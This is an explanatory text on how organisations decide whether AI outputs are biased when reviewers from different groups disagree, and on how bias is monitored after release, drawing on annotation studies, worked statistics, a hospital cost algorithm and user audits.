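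Until someone runs the trial, an organisation can check how much its own reviewers' findings overlap. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. If the two worked independently and all faults were equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. But if they think alike and nine faults appear on both lists, the estimate falls to about 13, the number they have already found. The review would then appear complete, even if there were many faults that neither reviewer could see.

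## Whose judgement counts when reviewers disagree?

After someone finds a doubtful output, the reviewers have to decide whether it is harmful. Suppose ten people read a chatbot's story in which the only Asian pupil is shy and brilliant at maths. The two Asian reviewers and two of the others call the story harmful, while the remaining six see nothing wrong with it. Under majority rule, the story passes by 6 votes to 4, although both Asian reviewers objected.

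The two Asian reviewers are in-group reviewers because they belong to the group the output concerns, and the other eight are out-group reviewers. Whether the in-group reviewers' judgements should count for more depends on whether in-group members judge such outputs differently, and on whether two people can represent their group.

### Do in-group reviewers see more harm?

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of reviewer in January 2024. In their STAR study, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break a given rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

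In-group annotators judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the two rules combined, the paper gives an out-group figure of 30% in the text but 39% in a table. The 30% is probably a mistake, because the out-group rate was 41% for each rule, so the combined rate should also be about 41%. In-group testers were no better at provoking failures. They got the chatbot to break the targeted rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for out-group testers.

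The annotators' written reasons suggest why the gap arose. In-group members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, such as the pupil who is brilliant at maths. Out-group members more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they cleared a conversation.

The 9-point gap for hate speech may not be entirely due to group membership. Only 17% of the conversations had both matched and unmatched annotators, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. Matched annotators were also told that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have encouraged them to find harm.

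In-group reviewers can also be more lenient than out-group reviewers. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group. Out-group annotators gave higher ratings than in-group annotators to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

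The two sides reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Some of this is ordinary variation between individuals. If 30% of people would call a post toxic, two randomly chosen panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time, even with no difference between groups. The direction of the differences is better evidence of a group difference, because chance alone would not consistently raise the ratings for one group.

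Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the in-group sees a problem and "amplified harm" when only the out-group does. Both terms imply that the in-group is right, and the researchers used in-group ratings as the correct labels, so their study can't show that in-group members judge more accurately. It does show that out-group reviewers are a poor substitute for in-group reviewers when the goal is to learn what the in-group thinks.

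The question annotators were asked may explain some of the amplified harm. Out-group annotators had to guess how a post would affect other people, and people may overestimate that effect. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated AI-generated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and the difference was smaller for women than for men.

### How much does background explain?

Group averages can differ even when most of the disagreement is between individuals. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ten demographic traits and three psychological factors explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings. Allowing the traits to interact, so that politics could matter more among people who had experienced abuse online, for example, raised this to about 7%.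 The content of the requests explained 27%.

The study's design limits how much raters' traits could explain. Everyone rated all the requests, which ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a rater's age or education can't explain why one request scored higher than another.

Even 2% can be enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose there are two groups of equal size whose average ratings differ by $d$ points, and all the ratings together have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each group's average is $d/2$ from the overall average, so the share of variance that group membership explains is

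$$R^2 = \frac{(d/2)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 30 points and $R^2$ is 0.023, $d$ is about 9 points. That would not change the outcome for a request that everyone rates near 5 or near 95. But suppose the ratings of a borderline request centre on 50, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. About 57% of one group would then rate it above 50, compared with 43% of the other. A large panel from the first group would probably block the request, and one from the second group would probably allow it.

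Two groups can also have similar average scores while disagreeing sharply on a few outputs. If they agree on 95 outputs out of 100 and differ by 40 points on the other five, their averages differ by only 2 points. Group membership then explains about 0.1% of the variance, yet the groups may reach opposite verdicts on all five.

However, the 2% is uncertain. With only 100 people, 13 traits unrelated to the ratings would still explain about 13% of the differences between people's average ratings by chance. If those differences made up 15% of all the variance, chance alone would produce about 2%. Li and colleagues report that most of the traits were statistically significant, but the model they describe for this test has no term for the individual rater. It therefore seems to treat one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about, say, the effect of education.

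### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Most projects collect only three to five ratings per item, too few to distinguish real disagreement from one rater's carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate speech dataset with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

Larger panels reduce this problem. For the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

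Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of a three-person panel would call it unsafe 35% of the time, compared with 32% for a panel of five and less than 2% for a panel of 104. A large panel therefore gives a stable result, but it can't settle whether 40% is enough to act on.

Professional safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts help write the rating guidelines, so they may apply them more strictly, but this doesn't make them better judges of what offends people.

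Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, examined which of the 104 raters tended to agree. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Neither age nor gender alone showed a significant pattern, but combinations of race and gender did. Alpha was 0.22 among white men and only 0.07 among Asian women. White men also chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with slightly less than two to one for all raters. There were only nine white men and nine Asian women, so the exact figures could easily change with different people. Still, a panel balanced by gender alone could have missed the pattern.

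### Finding out why they disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement: reviewers may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be unclear, or people may hold different values. A vote treats all three alike. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding and a clearer policy can remove an ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should prevail.

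They looked for these causes in the DICES ratings. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that predicted when that person would call a conversation unsafe, then compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, so it would have been a mistake to count their votes as a minority view. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly cover.

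It can be hard to tell whether reviewers disagree because a policy is unclear or because their values differ. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. The developer could add a rule about false beliefs, but writing it would mean choosing between the two views.

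Agreement can be misleading too. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how people label data, found that workers with insecure jobs may give the answer they think the client wants, because dissent can cost them money. People who check machine-suggested labels also tend to accept those that look plausible. To avoid this, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see anybody else's, and their pay should not depend on agreeing.

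### Five ways to reach a verdict

If the ten reviewers understood the task and still disagree about the maths story, the organisation needs a rule for deciding.

| Rule | Result for the story | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Passes, 6 to 4 | Every vote is worth the same, and the panel has the right mix of people |
| In-group priority | Harmful, 2 to 0 | Members notice things that others miss, and these two are typical of their group |
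| Arbitration | Depends on the arbitrator | Reasons matter more than numbers, and the arbitrator weighs them fairly |
| Chosen jury, half of it Asian | Harmful, with 62.5% of the vote | Whoever allocates the seats can justify the allocation |
| Reporting the spread | No verdict: 2 of 2 Asian and 2 of 8 other reviewers object | Somebody else will decide, and will use the breakdown |

A majority vote looks neutral, but the result depends on who was invited. In the example, all of the Asian reviewers and a quarter of the others object. If Asian reviewers make up a share $w$ of a larger panel with the same opinions, the share who object is

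$$w \times 1 + (1-w) \times 0.25$$

This exceeds one half when $w$ is more than one third. Whoever recruits the panel therefore in effect chooses the verdict, because with the same opinions in each group, a panel that is 20% Asian would pass the story and one that is 40% Asian would block it.

A simple majority vote also treats releasing a harmful story and blocking a harmless one as equally bad mistakes. Suppose each vote is a guess about the same fact, so that 4 votes out of 10 suggest a 40% chance that the story would do harm. If releasing a harmful story is twice as bad as blocking a harmless one, the organisation should block any story with more than a one-in-three chance of harm, including this one. This argument fails if the reviewers agree about the likely effects but disagree about whether those effects are wrong.

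In-group priority would block the maths story, but it isn't always the stricter rule. Suppose six of the eight out-group reviewers objected to a joke and neither of the in-group reviewers did. Majority rule would block the joke, but in-group priority would allow it. Suvarna and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen fairly often with content about women or Black people. An organisation that follows the in-group only when it objects is using a different rule, under which any group can block an output. The more groups have this power, the more harmless material the organisation will block.

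Weidinger and colleagues combined in-group priority with arbitration. Two annotators from the targeted group rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third member of the group read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. For the maths story, both Asian reviewers would have objected, so no arbitrator would have been needed.

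Arbitration brings out reasons that a vote would hide. Many disputes were about what the rule meant, for example whether a story about discrimination "promotes" it. Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side. However, two annotators could reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart. The researchers judged the arbitrators' reasoning by reading examples and did not test whether arbitration led to better decisions.

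With a chosen jury, the organisation openly decides the mix of reviewers instead of leaving it to recruitment. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that simulates such juries for online comments. It learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator allocates the seats, for example six to women and six to men. The system then repeatedly draws a jury of annotators that fits this allocation and averages their predicted ratings. The verdict is the median of those averages.

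Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. On average, the share of non-white people in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times. The new juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

Giving a group more seats doesn't add more opinions. If six of a jury's 12 seats go to Asian members but the organisation has heard from only two Asian reviewers, those two people's views fill all six seats. A 31-fold increase for a small group could likewise give a few annotators great influence. Organisations that set quotas should therefore also report how many real people supplied the views used to fill each one.

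Reporting the spread avoids false certainty, but a content filter still has to allow or block the story. Gordon and colleagues also object that a figure such as "40% call this harmful" doesn't show who disagrees or why. A breakdown by group shows who disagrees, and written reasons help explain why. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that voting theory includes rules that return several winning labels or a full distribution, so an organisation need not reduce every vote to one label.

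No calculation can show which rule is right, because each gives priority to different people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that where the stakes are high, the rule may need public or institutional justification as well as good predictions. An organisation should at least choose its rule before it sees the votes. Otherwise, a team that wants to release its product can pick whichever rule passes it. For an output that may demean a particular group, in-group priority seems a better starting point than a majority, provided the organisation asks more than two members of that group.

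### Can one member speak for a group?

People who share an identity can disagree strongly, even about words aimed at them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examines slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement within each group was low, with an alpha of 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women.

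The study had only 21 annotators, six to nine for each slur. They all came from professional networks for people in AI, so wide differences in education or technical knowledge are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Some of it may have arisen because the posts often gave little sign of who was speaking to whom. But telling annotators to assume that the author belonged to their group hardly helped. Agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18 with that assumption and 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider. In interviews, annotators linked their judgements to their families and personal histories.

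Having only two Asian reviewers is a serious objection to relying on their judgement. Even if they were a random sample of Asian people, their both objecting would be compatible with as few as 22% of the group objecting, since two reviewers would then both object about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). If five out of five objected, that lower limit would rise to about 55%. Many small panels have at most one reviewer from the group, which is very little evidence of what the group thinks.

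Even if two Asian people can't speak for Asian people in general, that doesn't justify majority rule, because eight people who aren't Asian can't speak for them either. The remedy is to ask more members of the group, which would also spread a task that some people find distressing.

### What demographic quotas miss

Choosing reviewers by race, sex and age assumes that these traits affect their judgement. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested this assumption in *Who and What?*, using four collections of ratings of hateful or offensive posts. Unlike many earlier analyses, theirs allowed for each annotator's general tendency to give high or low ratings. In the two collections they analysed in full, no demographic trait or general attitude predicted ratings on its own.

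Combinations of traits mattered. In one collection, age made a large difference to ratings only among people with strong political views. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. A group of reviewers could meet separate quotas for age and politics without including any older conservatives.

Even panels with the same demographic make-up can judge differently. When the researchers split the annotators of a third collection into two equal groups with similar backgrounds, only about half of the patterns they found appeared in both. In the fourth collection, the most consistent predictors were opinions about the post itself, such as whether the site should remove it. This finding is of limited use because people who want a post removed will tend to call it toxic.

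Demographic traits also do poorly at predicting an individual's judgements. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding them to a model of how each annotator labels toxic content did not significantly improve its predictions. A person's earlier judgements are more useful. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's ratings for 50 other requests were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the whole panel's average ratings instead.

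These findings are a reason not to use quotas as a substitute for asking people what they believe and have experienced. They don't show that an organisation can do without in-group reviewers. Race can be weakly linked to ratings across thousands of posts but strongly linked for a few of them, as the example of the five disputed outputs shows. Maurer and colleagues recommend, for instance, that many women of different backgrounds judge posts with slurs aimed at women.

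Asking many members of the relevant group about every output would be expensive, but an organisation can concentrate on the disputed ones. Suppose four people, including two from the group concerned, review each of 1,000 outputs and disagree on 150. Asking ten more members of that group about those 150 would take 1,500 extra reviews, compared with 10,000 for the whole set. The organisation could choose ten people who differ in age, politics and experience of the problem, and record their reasons along with their votes.

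## How is bias found after a system is in use?

Reviewers can judge only the outputs they see, and a system keeps producing new ones after its release. The pool of applicants changes, staff change how they respond to the scores, and the supplier may replace the model. So an organisation has to keep measuring errors in daily use, and it needs a way for people to report faults that nobody thought to measure.

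### Why an earlier review stops being enough

El Arab and colleagues reviewed studies that linked changes in the performance of hospital models to new laboratory tests, different scanners, a different mix of patients and the COVID-19 period. In one study, a model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its risk estimates drifted away from the real rates. A hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this drift.

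Some harms are too small to detect in a trial but affect many people once a system is in use. A pilot of 1,600 cases would not reveal a half-percentage-point difference between two groups' false positive rates. But if a national agency handles a million honest applications a year from the disadvantaged group, that difference would lead it to wrongly flag 5,000 more people.

Other harms arise only when many organisations use the same system. Suppose ten landlords each refuse half of their applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant is about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same score and threshold, the chance is 50%, but no single landlord's records would show this.

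### Monitoring step by step

A public agency that has released a benefit tool could monitor it as follows:

1. Log every case. The log holds the form as the tool received it, the score, the threshold, the tool's version number, the officer's decision and any later correction. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether errors rose after an update.
2. Obtain group information lawfully. The agency could invite applicants to state their sex, age and ethnic group, tell them that answering is optional, and store the answers where officers can't see them. An analyst would link them to the log only to calculate results for each group.
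3. Compare error rates over time. Each month, investigators who haven't seen the scores check a random sample of files, both flagged and unflagged. The analyst compares each group's error rates with those of other groups and with its own earlier rates.
4. Set alarm limits in advance, so that nobody can explain away a bad month after seeing it.
5. Name the person who must act when a limit is passed. That person needs a deadline and the authority to change the threshold, restore an earlier version or switch the tool off.

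Information about which groups people belong to is often missing. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to collect data on race and ethnicity. Yet *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites complaints that American health systems don't collect these data uniformly, completely or promptly.

An alarm limit has to allow for chance. If a group's normal false positive rate is $p$ and the monthly sample includes $n$ honest applicants from that group, a common limit is

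$$p + k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where a larger $k$ makes the alarm less sensitive. Suppose $p$ is 10% and $n$ is 400. With $k = 2$ the limit is 13%, and with $k = 3$ it is 14.5%. An agency watching ten groups of this size would get a false alarm about every five months with $k = 2$, and about every six years with $k = 3$. But if one group's true rate rose to 13%, the alarm would take about two months to sound with $k = 2$ and more than five months with $k = 3$. Since a false alarm costs some staff time and a missed one leaves honest people under investigation, $k = 2$ seems the better choice here.

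A small city would need much longer. If it checks 100 random files a month and a group makes up 10% of applicants, it will take more than three years to check 400 people from that group.

### The applicants a lender refuses

The agency can investigate any application, but some organisations never learn whether a refusal was a mistake. A lender that approves 60% of applicants finds out which of them repay, but not whether the other 40% would have repaid, because they never received a loan.

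Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply, the lender approves 600, and 540 of those repay. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of all creditworthy applicants whom the lender turned away. If $q$ is the share of the 400 refused applicants who would have repaid, then

$$\text{wrongful refusal rate} = \frac{400q}{540 + 400q}$$

| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Creditworthy people refused | Wrongful refusal rate |
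|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 120 | 18% |
| 80% | 320 | 37% |
| 100% | 400 | 43% |

The lender's records are the same in all four rows. Two groups could therefore have identical approval and repayment rates even if the lender refused creditworthy people in one group twice as often as in the other. A monitor that used only the repayment records would show equal treatment.

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. To estimate $q$ within 5 percentage points when it is about 60%, the lender would need about 370 random approvals in each group. About 148 of the 370 would default. If each default lost the lender £3,000, it would lose about £444,000 per group, and those borrowers would have debts and damaged credit records.

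The lender can reduce the losses by giving better risks a higher chance of approval. Suppose it approves one in five of the 200 refused applicants just below its cut-off and one in 50 of the 200 further down. Each person who repays then counts as five people in the upper band or 50 in the lower one. If 32 of the 40 approved in the upper band repay and two of the four in the lower band do, the estimate is 32 × 5 + 2 × 50 = 260 creditworthy people refused, a wrongful refusal rate of 33%. The lender loses less money this way but gets a less precise estimate, because a single extra repayment in the lower band would add 50 people. The method also can't measure wrongful refusals among applicants who have no chance of approval.

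Follow-up samples are safer where no loan is involved. The benefit agency can check a random sample of unflagged files, though this takes staff time and intrudes on honest people. Outside data are cheaper still. A credit bureau may have records showing whether a refused applicant repaid another lender, but that loan may have had a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People whom every lender refused won't appear in the bureau's repayment records, and a group that faces discrimination across the market will have more such people.

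### When decisions shape the data

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions affect the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose 10% of applications are wrong in each of two districts, but officers have been checking 200 files in the north and 100 in the south. They find 20 wrong applications in the north and 10 in the south. If the office divides next year's 300 checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again check 200 files in the north and 100 in the south. Each year's records will seem to justify checking the north more, although both districts have the same error rate.

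Feedback can also make a good system look bad. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless doctors intervene, and a model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors respond to the alarms and prevent 40 of the 80 cases. The records then show that 60 patients deteriorated and that the model had flagged 40 of them. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of alarms that seem correct falls from 53% to 27%, because the 40 patients whom doctors kept from deteriorating are counted as false alarms.

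This can reverse a comparison between groups. If doctors ignored every alarm for a second group of patients, the measured sensitivity for that group would stay at 80%. A bias monitor would show the model working worse for the first group, whose patients had received better care. El Arab and colleagues describe research in which monitoring that accounted for feedback avoided harmful decisions to retrain a model. Hiding the output for a random share of patients would also give a fair measurement, but a hospital could hardly justify withholding alarms it believed to be accurate.

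### The health-risk algorithm

A monitor can also fail because it checks predictions against the wrong outcome. The American health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which used future cost to measure patients' needs, is a clear example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing support and appointments. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

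The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would not have raised an alarm. But at the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

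The difference arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The chronic illness model was slightly less useful to a hospital that wanted to find expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

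The larger rise mentioned earlier, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows the size of the disparity, but a hospital that only changed the label should expect a rise closer to the near doubling in the experiment. Even the new label may understate need, because people who see doctors less often have fewer recorded illnesses.

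Doctors' judgement corrected little, if any, of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing people at random from each score band would have given 18.3%, and the difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the sickest people in each band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers could find the cause because the hospital's data included the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, along with insurance claims and medical records. An outsider with only the scores could not have found it. The medical records covered patients inside and outside the programme, so the researchers did not face the lender's problem. Any organisation that buys a system and keeps good records could give researchers similar access.

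Later researchers have tried to make such errors easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity, which compared cost and chronic illness as possible labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. AEquity can help a hospital choose among the outcomes it has recorded, but someone still has to suspect that the label is flawed and record a better one.

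### How users find faults

People who use a system or are subject to its decisions sometimes notice a fault that isn't in any log. They may complain or compare results with one another. In 2020, Twitter users exposed the bias in the site's photo-cropping software, described earlier, by posting pairs of photographs. In May 2021, the company began showing standard photographs uncropped, according to an account reposted by Machine Learning Times.

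In August 2021, Twitter held a bias bounty, a competition that pays people who find bias. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the company awarded $7,000 in prizes for harms found in its photo-cropping software. Twitter took little commercial risk, since it was already removing the software from most photographs. Penn State's *Center for Socially Responsible AI announces winners of 'Bias-a-thon' held last November* describes a similar contest, in which students and staff submitted more than 80 prompts that had produced biased outputs from popular AI tools. Because bounties reward striking examples, they can show that a fault exists but reveal little about how common it is.

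Users can also spot bias that comparing error rates between groups of users would miss. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example, ChatGPT said that Captain Cook's visit "ended tragically", but left out that he had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. This bias is in how the answer portrays a group, so it can exist even if every user receives the same answer. The educators wanted tools that would flag such answers, show whose account an answer gave, and trace its sources as Hawaiian tradition traces the genealogy of knowledge.

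### Two structured user audits

Structured tools are meant to turn such observations into evidence that developers can use. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for testing an image generator. Users compare images from two prompts side by side, browse examples from expert audits, and see which topics others have covered. They then fill in a report form, describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like.

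In a trial, 45 students at an American university tested Stable Diffusion and filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside those for "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality. Students who viewed more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on those examples.

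Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies then looked at the reports. Eight of them valued the explanations of why an output seemed harmful and to whom, and some said they could learn more from such reports than from users' preferences. One said that a checkbox marking a report as relevant to the writer's own identity would let the team give that report more weight without collecting more detailed demographic data. Their responses were hypothetical because the reports concerned a product that wasn't theirs, and the study does not show that any developer fixed a fault.

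Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops on search results with 21 people, recruited mainly around a Scottish university. The participants searched Wikipedia for "famous doctor" using an older keyword method and a newer AI ranker. On a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, the AI ranker scored 1, the maximum, and the keyword method scored 0.09. But participants noticed that nearly all the AI ranker's results were about dead men, most of them European.

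The relevance score could not have shown this, but the workshop may have helped participants notice it, because the organisers had just shown them a search for "chemist" whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity. Participants were worse at spotting a fault they had not been prepared for. The researchers had added words to a biography so that it rose from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants accepted the results as genuine until the organisers repeatedly told them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted the AI ranker because it had done well earlier.

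The workshops gave developers a list of concerns and requests, but no tested fixes. Participants wanted to know where articles came from and how the system ranked them, and to have a way to report or contest a result. One compared filtering biased results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

### What a report can and can't show

Reports of bias depend on who writes them. In the WeAudit trial, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and no report combined age with sexual orientation or disability with education. Complaints are skewed in the same way. Suppose a benefit tool wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If 30% of the first group complain and 5% of the second, perhaps because people in the second group fear the authorities, the agency will receive 30 complaints from the first group and five from the second. The agency would be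 wrong to conclude that the tool treats the second group better.

Some reports of bias are false alarms. If a model draws men and women equally often, a set of six images will show only one sex about 3% of the time. WeAudit's students tried about five sets of prompts for each report, or roughly 820 in all. If every set had asked for six pictures of a person, about 26 would have shown only one sex by chance. A developer should run a reported prompt several hundred times and count how often each sex appears before changing anything.

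Asking other users to confirm a report is less reliable. On average, about 80% of the 84 crowdworkers who checked WeAudit's reports understood why the writer saw harm, and most of the disputed reports were unclear. But in a few cases, most of the crowdworkers missed a harm that the researchers understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that these writers came from groups with few members among the crowdworkers. A developer that discarded every report without majority support would lose some of the observations it had asked for.

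Even a clear and accurate report may have no effect, because none of these schemes requires the developer to respond. The company evaluators said they would prioritise faults that surprised other users, and one explained that these might attract media attention. This favours faults that embarrass the company over common, unsurprising ones. A developer could reduce this problem by promising to reply within a fixed time and publishing how many reports it accepted, rejected and fixed. A right to have the decision itself reviewed would help the people affected more.

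### How often do organisations monitor and withdraw systems?

There is little published evidence on monitoring, even in medicine. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, selected from 1,214 database records. They found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice, and no trials comparing monitoring methods. One of the few detailed accounts describes a service that tracked technical failures and users' feedback, changed the rules for sending images to the software, and eventually replaced a model.

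Hospitals may monitor their systems more often than the review suggests, because it left out suppliers' documents, regulators' databases and hospitals' internal reports, where a decision to switch off a model would most likely appear. But if those records stay private, hospitals can't learn from one another's failures.

Hospitals that find a bias have few fixes that have been shown to work in daily care. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) assessed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias. They rated 11 as preliminary technical evidence, five as clinically validated, and none as tested in live clinical use. Their search ended in October 2024, so it missed newer work, and several of the 16 studies did not concern demographic groups.

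### When operational records mislead

Large amounts of operational data don't guarantee a fair comparison. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to show why in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California has collected reports of disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves automated mode, and a federal regulator collects reports of crashes. Both help officials notice problems, but officials can't use either to rank companies by safety.

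Several of the federal crash reports may describe the same crash, and the reports don't include the number of miles driven. Suppose one company reports 12 crashes and another 30. If the first drove one million miles and the second five million, the second had half as many crashes per mile. Even that comparison would be unfair if the second company drove mostly on quiet roads, or if its cars recorded minor bumps that the other's missed.

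Better comparisons often depend on the company's own data. Waymo's researchers could compare crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers because they knew where and how far the cars had driven. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best access to the evidence also has an interest in the result. They recommend publishing the definitions and methods and letting independent researchers repeat the analysis.

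Records of bias have the same weaknesses. If a benefit agency overturns 60 decisions for one group and 30 for another, the first group may have faced more errors, had more applicants or had better access to legal advice. To tell these apart, the agency needs to know how many honest people from each group applied, how many the tool flagged and how many appealed. It may not be able to reconstruct those numbers years later, so it should decide before release which comparisons to make and record the data for them from the first day.
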